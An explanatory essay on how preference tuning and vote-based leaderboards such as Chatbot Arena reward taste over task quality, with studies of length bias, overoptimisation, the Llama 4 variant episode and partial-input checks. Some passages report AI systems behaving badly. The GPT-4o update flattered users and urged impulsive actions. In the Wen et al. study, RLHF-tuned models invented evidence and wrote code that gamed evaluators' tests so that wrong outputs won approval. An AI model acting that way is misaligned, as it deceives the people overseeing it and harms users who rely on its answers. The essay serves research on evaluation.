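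With a large $\beta$, whether tuning makes a kind of response more common depends almost entirely on whether its average reward is higher, but with a small $\beta$, a few very high rewards can outweigh a low average. Suppose lists make up 20% of responses before tuning. All prose responses score 0.5, nine lists in ten score 0, and the tenth scores 2, so lists have the lower average. With a $\beta$ of 2, their share falls to 19%, but with a $\beta$ of 0.5 it rises to 37%. A developer who compares only average rewards could therefore miss a taste that spreads under stronger optimisation.

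Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They show that, with unlimited data and light tuning, agreement increases if annotators' average log-odds favour responses that agree with a false belief over responses that correct it. Agreement can therefore fall even if most annotators prefer the agreeing response in most pairs. For example, if annotators pick the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11 and light tuning makes the model agree less.

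To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

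The second result partly follows from the mathematics, since reward scores both sorted the prompts and picked the responses. But it could have failed, because the prompts were sorted using responses that a different model wrote on request. The first result is mildly encouraging, since the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but a version of the model tuned by reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than before that tuning. The net effect depends on the size of each gap and how often the starting model agrees, as well as the number of prompts.

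### How much of the gain came from length

The clearest measurements of how tuning spreads a taste concern response length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tuned models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open questions, and Stack uses upvotes on technical answers. RLCD contains no human choices, and its losing responses came from a model told to be unhelpful.

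The researchers grouped responses whose lengths were within 20 tokens (word pieces) of each other and measured how much of the rise in reward remained within the groups. They also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by OpenAI models simulating the annotators.

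| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after ordinary tuning | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because the WebGPT responses before and after tuning hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15%, and length still explained most of the gain.

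A reward for length alone did about as well as one learned from preferences, but training on it must have changed something else that the judges liked. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight samples gave responses that averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model wrote longer responses by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-only model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The extra description may have been useful, or the simulated judges may just have had a taste for it.

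Tripling the penalty shortened the average WebGPT response from 230 tokens to 120 but cut the reward gain from 0.82 to 0.20. The simulated judges preferred the ordinary tuned model on all three datasets.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates judged by GPT-4 also fell when the training moved a model too far from its starting point. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't remove the decline. Smaller models, and models that training had moved less, relied more on simple features such as length.

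Evidence that tuning spreads a confident tone is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 was more assertive than other models of similar rated quality. Meta had tuned Llama 2 with a large amount of human preference data, which could have taught it to sound confident. But the models also differed in size, training text and how well they followed instructions about style, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

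### When more tuning lowers the true reward

In the list example, tuning replaced one style with another that was equally good. Strong optimisation can also make responses worse by the annotators' own standard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this cheaply in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human annotators and treating its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices within 90,000 pairs of responses, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' rewards kept rising, while the true reward rose to a peak and then fell.

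If $d$ is the square root of the divergence between the tuned model and the starting model, these formulas fitted the true reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true reward peaked later and higher.

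The researchers suggest that the decline comes mainly from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. In other experiments, the researchers had seen tuned models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

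In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The true reward depended on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty's strength, although they warn that this could depend on the training settings. By their formula, covering the same distance in $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add $b\,d \log k$ to the true reward. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that every round behaves like the first.

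More data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. With $M$ comparisons, the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. In their theory, the divergence that a developer can safely allow grows with $\log M$, so ten times as much data raises the limit by about 2.3.

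Both experiments leave out the effect of annotators' tastes, because they treat the large reward model's score as the true reward. If that model gives padded responses higher scores, padding counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people really want. More data should narrow the first gap because random errors average out, but it won't correct a taste that most annotators share. The reward model will only learn that taste more accurately. Task quality may therefore start to fall while annotators' approval is still rising.

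Severe cases may be easier to detect than mild ones. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found, across four language models and 15 datasets, that responses exploiting the reward model looked unlike anything the starting model wrote when compared in the reward model's internal representation. A rise in lists from 20% to 65% might not stand out, because the starting model already wrote many lists.

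### A habit in models from 2026

Much of this evidence comes from older models, but newer ones have recognisable habits too. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted uses of the phrase "rather than". They gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 language-processing papers from 2019 and asked for full papers. The phrase appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the original papers, 0.08 times in GPT-4o's versions and 1.98 times in GPT-6 Sol's. On a subset of the papers, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 used it just over 0.7 times per 1,000 words.

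Annotators' choices could have encouraged this. In two datasets of human preferences, the phrase raised a response's odds of winning by 37% and 24% at equal length. Four open reward models also scored sentences with a "rather than" clause higher than versions with a different clause of the same length, in 67% to 71% of cases. Tuning raises such an odds ratio to the power $1/\beta$, according to the formula for the optimum. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the 37% advantage would make the odds of using the phrase 23 times as high.

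In the most direct test, Zamaraeva and colleagues ran the same task on Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, and found the phrase no more common after preference tuning. The test is weak because the phrase was rare at every stage and the model judge behind Tülu 3's preference data barely favoured it (a 9% rise in the odds). But GPT-4o didn't overuse the phrase either, so preference tuning doesn't always cause overuse. The developers of the newer commercial models haven't published the data needed to determine the cause.

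The study shows why annotators may not notice a taste spreading. Two of the researchers, who didn't know where each sentence came from, were annoyed by only about one in ten uses of the phrase in papers from 2026. Those papers used it eight times on average, so the researchers estimate that about half of them contain at least one use that would annoy a given reader. An annotator who compares two short responses sees the phrase only once or twice and has little reason to object.

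### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too eager to please. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, decided by that Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health.

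The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how a change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point from a flattering response and user ratings add 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.2 points, but with the weights swapped, it raises the score by 0.2. If 5% of the starting model's responses were flattering and $\beta$ were 0.1, tuning with the first weights would reduce that share to under 1%, and tuning with the swapped weights would increase it to 28%.

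Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations found no serious problem, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' response. The user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so a trial that counted them again was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of flattery.

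Users also rated replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent annotators, because people who hold a mistaken belief will favour a response that confirms it. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture but can't confirm it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish separate results for each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

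Whether a response flatters depends on what the user said, so flattery isn't strictly an input-independent preference. A reward for agreement can push a model towards opposite answers for two users who disagree. But flattery spreads through tuning in the same way as a taste for lists, because agreeing with the user can raise the reward on almost any prompt. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

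## When a preference score stops tracking task quality

People who tried the GPT-4o update before its release liked it, even though it flattered users. A ranking built on votes can similarly place a model above one that does its tasks better.

As with the two library summaries, the log-odds that a model wins a vote are its lead in task quality, $\Delta q$, plus its lead in taste, $\Delta t$. The model that is worse at the task is therefore ranked higher when its lead in taste is larger than its deficit in task quality. Suppose a model is behind by 0.3 on the task and ahead by 0.8 on taste. Its overall lead is 0.5, the same as the padded summary's, so it also wins 62% of votes, and its rating is about 87 points above its rival's. On task quality alone, it would win 43% of votes and be rated about 52 points below its rival.

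A taste lead of 0.8 is large but plausible. It raises a 50% win rate to 69%, the effect Movva and colleagues estimated for headings, lists and bold text on Arena. The lead would be much smaller between two models that format their responses alike.

The condition assumes that both leads are the same on every prompt. When they vary, serious failures can count for too little, because a vote records which response won but not by how much. Suppose a model trails its rival by 10 on task quality on one prompt in ten, equals it on the rest, and leads by 0.8 on taste on every prompt. Its average task deficit is 1.0, which is larger than its taste lead. But it wins 69% of votes on the nine prompts where task quality is equal and loses almost every vote on the tenth, so it still wins 62% overall. Someone who needs a model for work where a single bad failure could do serious harm should probably choose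 the rival.

### When trainers and testers share tastes

A model's learned taste wins votes only if the voters share it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a March 2025 paper on private evaluation, warned that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a developer could gain from such overfitting. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

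Researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's responses with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
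|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena's kind of test, which seems right, but the gains need not come from matching voters' tastes. Training on Arena conversations also gives a model practice at the tasks Arena users set, so some of the improvement may be in task quality. MMLU scores can't distinguish between these explanations, since a model could get much better at conversation without learning more facts.

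Arena, then called LMArena, objected that ArenaHard uses a model judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a gain from targeted training would carry over to human votes.

Arena's supply of new prompts only partly protects against memorised answers, because some prompts repeat. In a sample of about 197,000 single-turn conversations that Cohere received through Arena, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by a fifth. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

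Tastes differ between groups of judges. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write answers that would reach four different levels of popularity on question-and-answer sites. To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. On the real sites, popularity was more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing. They then trained a predictor on the models' answers and had it pick the most popular of four real ones. It was right 24% to 26% of the time, the same as guessing. A model tuned to please other models might therefore gain little popularity with these sites' users, though upvotes also depend on factors other than the text, such as when it was posted.

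A second arena with different voters offers a partial check. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena of the same name. By February 2026, that arena had collected over 250,000 votes. Nearly 90% of its prompts were in French, and schools and universities use it widely. Arena's users lean towards software developers, so a model that owed its rank there to developers' tastes should do worse on compar:IA. The comparison would not detect a taste that both groups share. Termignon and colleagues say that their leaderboard reflects users' relative preferences, not performance on specific tasks.

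### When the question is open

An open-ended question lets each voter decide how much taste should count. In the RoSE study, GPT-3 beat the smaller systems when annotators rated summaries against the article and lost when they looked for particular facts. More precise instructions can reduce the weight of taste, but may not reduce it enough to correct the ranking. In the example above, cutting the taste lead from 0.8 to 0.4 still leaves the worse model with 52% of the votes. The better model wins only once the taste lead falls below 0.3.

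Arena itself has started to measure narrower things. In June 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it opened a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. The leaderboard uses signals from real sessions, such as whether users download the files a model produces, express disapproval or have to ask again.

Narrower measures can also be wrong. The agent leaderboard's original "steerability" score counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge. In October, it replaced a score for recovering from failed commands, which had also given no credit to a model whose commands never failed.

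### When task quality is costly to check

Voters can reward task quality only to the extent that they notice it. If they notice a share $c$ of the difference in quality, the log-odds of a model winning a vote become $c\,\Delta q + \Delta t$, where $\Delta q$ is its lead in task quality and $\Delta t$ is its lead in taste. A model that is behind by 1.0 on quality and ahead by 0.8 on taste gets 45% of the votes if voters notice the whole difference in quality and 57% if they notice half.

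In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They tuned one copy with a reward model trained on Arena votes and another with a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments.

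The second task was programming, for which the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program. They were paid more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model they were judging. The last row of the table covers questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning.

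| | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Tuning barely changed how often the models were right. If we assume that rate stayed the same, we can use the first two rows to calculate how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Each additional wrong output that evaluators approve raises both the approval rate and their error rate, while each additional right one raises approval and lowers their error rate by the same amount. Adding the two changes cancels the right outputs and counts the wrong ones twice, so half the sum is the rise in approved wrong outputs, as a share of all outputs.

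In programming, the whole 14-point rise in approval came from approval of wrong answers. When the reward came from Arena votes, wrong answers accounted for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise. When the reward came from judged arguments, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approval of right ones fell by 4.8, so evaluators were correct less than half the time.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. People evaluating the answers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was tuned, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after tuning. When Wen and colleagues also tuned models directly on correctness, those models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement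 learning in general.

The tuned models' wrong answers were more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, the tuned model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations and statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untuned model invented evidence too, but it was often irrelevant or made no sense. In programming, the tuned model's code was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. One of its programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

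This is stronger evidence that tuning can hide mistakes than that it exploits input-independent preferences, because invented evidence has to fit the question. The time limit also matters, because few people can read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues reply that public voters often spend only a minute or so. But those voters see two responses at once, and they might check the answers when the two disagree.

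The models were small and are now old. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but people also give them longer and harder tasks, where mistakes may be just as hard to find.

### When competing models are close

A small difference in taste is enough to reverse the order of two nearly equal models, and Arena's leading models were very close by late 2026. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the top ten text models for 23–29 November with scores from 1527 down to 1501. By Arena's formula, the first model would win about 54% of decisive votes against the tenth and about 56% against the thirtieth, which scored 1482.

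A model that had the formatting advantage of 0.8 in a fifth of its comparisons would gain enough points to cover the 26-point gap between tenth and first place. Arena adjusts its scores for style, which should remove part of this effect, but not the effect of tastes that the adjustment doesn't measure.

More votes can't separate annotators' taste from task quality in a preference score. Claude Opus 4.6 had over 84,000 votes, which narrowed the interval around its score to ±3 points but didn't show how much of the score was due to taste.

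Arena's leaderboard for web development orders the models differently. Four models were in the top ten of both:

| Model | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 (1st) | 1769 (4th) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 (3rd) | 1765 (5th) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 (5th) | 1820 (2nd) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 (8th) | 1822 (1st) |

The two boards use separate scales, so only the order and the gaps are comparable. The gaps at the top were wider for web development, with 77 points between first and tenth place. OpenAI had four models in the web development top ten but none in the text top ten.

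One possible reason is that voters can see whether a web page works, so quality has more influence on their votes. Another is that the leading models differ more in coding than in conversation. We can't tell these explanations apart from the scores. Some entries, including both Claude models in the table, also ran at different effort settings on the two boards.

### When developers choose among many variants

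In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of open models. The version of its Maverick model that had competed on LMArena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also said that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what LMArena expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head battles, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its policy.

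The case shows a developer tuning a model for voters, but LMArena's statement doesn't establish that the tuning made the model worse at its tasks. An example from Surge AI, which supplies human data to AI developers, suggests it did. When asked the time, the model reportedly produced several bulleted options with bold text and emojis but never answered.

Surge AI also rechecked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It is hard to know how much to trust that figure, because the company has a commercial interest in doubting free public votes and its reviewers have their own tastes. Chiang and colleagues, who built Arena, had found good agreement between voters and experts.

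Singh and colleagues found that the experimental model was one of many. They collected battles from the site between January and March 2025, identified the anonymous models, and counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. A developer could see how each variant scored, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

Choosing the top-scoring variant inflates the score even when the variants are identical, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

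Arena correctly replied that the identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error. This doesn't answer the concern, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that error. The 38-point gap between the different versions is probably not all luck, though their margins of error also overlap slightly.

The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

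That estimate looks like the effect of luck alone. In November 2026, a model with about 4,300 votes had an interval of ±10 points. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 5 points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 11 points above their average.

Real variants differ in how well they suit voters' tastes and how well they perform tasks, as well as in luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants, and these three factors affect their ratings independently, with standard deviations of 20 points for taste, 10 for task quality and 10 for luck. On average, the top scorer will be about 49 points above the mean, with roughly 33 of those points coming from taste, 8 from task quality and 8 from luck. New votes would remove the 8 points of luck but not the 33 points of taste, because the new voters like the same things.

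Arena argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if "best" means the model voters prefer. Selecting the top-scoring variant would also improve task quality if the variants differed mainly in task quality. With the figures above, selection mostly improves the model's fit to voters' tastes.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. According to The Decoder, LMArena also said that it ranks only released models, not internal test results. Willison found an earlier version of this reply disappointing because it did not address whether developers could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

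Testing more variants also gives a developer more data about what voters like. When Cohere went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%.

LMArena accused "The Leaderboard Illusion" of undercounting open models by putting their share at 8.8%, when its own figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding models with downloadable weights brings the paper's total to nearly 39%.

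### Arena's rules in late 2026

The rules have changed since then, but developers can still choose among variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, allows them to test several unreleased models under anonymous labels if capacity permits. Arena shares the results privately, along with conversation data to help developers improve their models. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to about three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal, though it now keeps a public list of retired models, which the researchers had also requested.

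LMArena now treats the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. Under its 2025 rules, a score was provisional only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and it stayed provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The current rule helps correct scores that were high by luck, but it doesn't correct for models tuned to voters' tastes.

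Arena's rules would now make a repeat of the Llama 4 episode harder. A developer that wants a score published before the public release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that can change a model's style, but the October version no longer includes that provision. The rules don't stop a developer from tuning the released model itself to voters' tastes, and a rule that did would be hard to write.

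Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles partway through. These voters favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores, which it can do because it knows each response's position and each model's developer. To remove the effect of a taste for reassuring language, someone would first have to suspect that taste and find a way to measure it.

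### When votes should still give the right order

Votes should rank models most reliably when the models differ widely in task quality. A taste advantage of 0.8 in log-odds is worth 139 rating points, so it can't reverse a 200-point gap in task quality that voters can see. It could still make that gap look much smaller or larger than it is.

Rankings can also be right when every model has learned the same tastes. If all the leading developers tune equally well for lists and confident prose, their models appeal to these tastes almost equally, and votes depend on task quality again. The models may all be worse for it, and a model whose developer refuses to tune for these tastes will rank too low. A leaderboard can therefore rank the leading models correctly while encouraging their developers to train them to pad responses.

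Some evidence shows approval and narrower measures improving together. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in preference comparisons and made up information about half as often. On Arena, the three leading models on the agent board in late November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon) were also in the text top ten. But their order differed, and Fable 5.2 led the agent board by a wide margin while scoring about the same on text as the older Opus 4.6. The agent board also relies partly on users' reactions, so it isn't an independent test of correctness.

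Few published studies compare Arena's current rankings with objectively marked tests. ArenaHard's high correlation with Arena is not such a comparison, because ArenaHard's scores are also based on preferences, those of a model judge. Singh and colleagues did test their three Cohere models on MMLU, which is objectively marked. The model trained on the most Arena data won more than twice as many comparisons as the one trained on none, but it scored slightly lower on MMLU.

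## Testing whether an evaluation rewards responses regardless of the input

An evaluator can use four checks to test how much judges rely on the input, even without objectively marked answers. Most take little effort, but each can mislead, mainly because models that write well often do their tasks well too.

The idea comes from older research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. The task should require both sentences. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypotheses, and it got 67% right on a dataset called SNLI, where always giving the most common answer gets 34%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. Words such as "nobody"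 and "sleeping" suggested a contradiction, and general words such as "outdoors" suggested a true statement. Researchers call a classifier that is given only part of the input a partial-input baseline. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier did clearly better than always giving the most common answer on six of ten datasets.

### Rating responses without the input

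One group of judges rates the responses without seeing the prompt or source document, though they need to know what kind of text they are rating. A second group rates the same responses in the normal way. The evaluator then averages each model's scores within each group and correlates the two sets of averages.

No one should be in both groups. When Liu and colleagues ran this check on news summaries, some people were. A judge who dislikes long sentences will give summaries with long sentences lower scores both times, which raises the correlation even if other judges don't share the dislike.

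For individual responses, the correlation can look low just because ratings are noisy. If $r_{bn}$ is the correlation between blind and normal ratings, and $r_{bb}$ and $r_{nn}$ are the correlations between two independent groups of blind judges and two independent groups of normal judges, a standard correction for noise is

$$\frac{r_{bn}}{\sqrt{r_{bb}\,r_{nn}}}$$

If the blind correlation is 0.5 and the other two correlations are both 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.83. An evaluator who looked only at the 0.5 would overestimate how much the input mattered.

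A low correlation between models' average blind and normal scores can also be falsely reassuring. If every model has learned the same taste, their blind scores will hardly differ and so can't predict much about differences in their normal scores, even if that taste raises every model's normal score.

An evaluator can run this test on a model judge by leaving the input out of the judge's instructions. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three model judges this way on texts that people had checked against their sources. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty texts it flagged and the share of sound texts it passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.775 to 0.795 with the source and 0.565 to 0.587 without it.

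One example shows why a judge does so badly without the retrieved passages. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had found did not give enough information. The judge found nothing wrong with this reply in three separate runs. When it was given the passages, it identified one that put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot.

### Predicting the winner from the responses alone

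A partial-input baseline for preferences requires a set of comparisons with recorded winners. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the general procedure, which is to choose which part of the input to keep, cut the training and test examples down to that part, then train a model from scratch and test it. The part to keep could be the two responses without their prompt, or just their lengths and the names of the models that wrote them. The evaluator then compares the result with guessing and with a predictor that is also given the prompt, as Movva and colleagues did with their preference datasets.

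In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this check to EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watched a video and chose the better of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven generators wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different generators. The researchers excluded ties, which left 1,625 pairs, and measured performance with weighted F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is similar but not identical to accuracy.

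| Predictor | All pairs | Pairs against the generator's record |
|---|---|---|
| Length and generator only | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Always choose the generator with the better record | 64.8 | 0 |
| Trained model that reads both descriptions | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Trained model that also gets video frames and sound | 66.8 | 27.5 |

A predictor given only each description's length and generator did about as well as trained models with 7 billion parameters. Most of its success came from the generator, since length alone scored 56.1. The trained models' input did not include the generator's identity, but they could have detected it from the wording, because a simple word-based classifier identified the generator 99.5% of the time.

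The last column covers the 552 pairs in which the annotator preferred the generator that won less often. The length-and-generator predictor scored only 9.8 on these pairs, mostly because of how Yang and colleagues selected them. It had learned little beyond choosing the generator with the better record, which is wrong on all of them by definition.

The trained models' low scores on these pairs are more interesting, because those models could read the descriptions. They chose the generator with the better record about 80% of the time without the video and 73% with it. But each label came from a single annotator, so some may be wrong, and even an excellent judge would then score low on these pairs. Suppose the generator with the better record wrote the better description in 82% of pairs, and annotators chose wrongly a quarter of the time. The labels would then favor that generator in 66% of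 pairs, as they do in EmoPrefer. A judge that was always right would match 75% of all the labels, but only 40% of those that favored the other generator.

A comparison on 310 pairs of similar length avoids this problem. The model that only read the descriptions scored 65.6, and the one that also had the video scored 65.3. If the labels depended on what was in the video, the second model should have scored higher, although models of this size may be poor at reading emotions from video. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can reach current scores on EmoPrefer without checking either description against the video. They don't claim that the annotators ignored the video. A generator may have a good record because it describes emotions accurately.

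A successful partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists, not that judges use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), who call these baselines "agnostic warning signs", tested this for language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 600 examples that a simple classifier could get right and edited the context to change the correct answer, leaving the sentence containing the clues unchanged. A model trained on complete examples got at least 75% right for most kinds of change, so it was using the context despite the clues, though it got only 42% right when the answer went from "neither" to "true".

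Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that when the input contains a clue to the answer, some judges may depend on it while others don't. They studied benchmarks in which a model judge must find the step where an AI agent went wrong. In one set of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the error because of how the benchmark's developers had inserted the error. Picking the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, judges trained on the benchmark's labels lost 31 to 99 percentage points of accuracy, while two judges without that training lost at most 9.

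A judge and a baseline can also get the same score while using different information. On another of these benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one step at a time each got 82 of 163 cases right. But GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 cases that the classifier got wrong, so it was clearly judging the cases differently.

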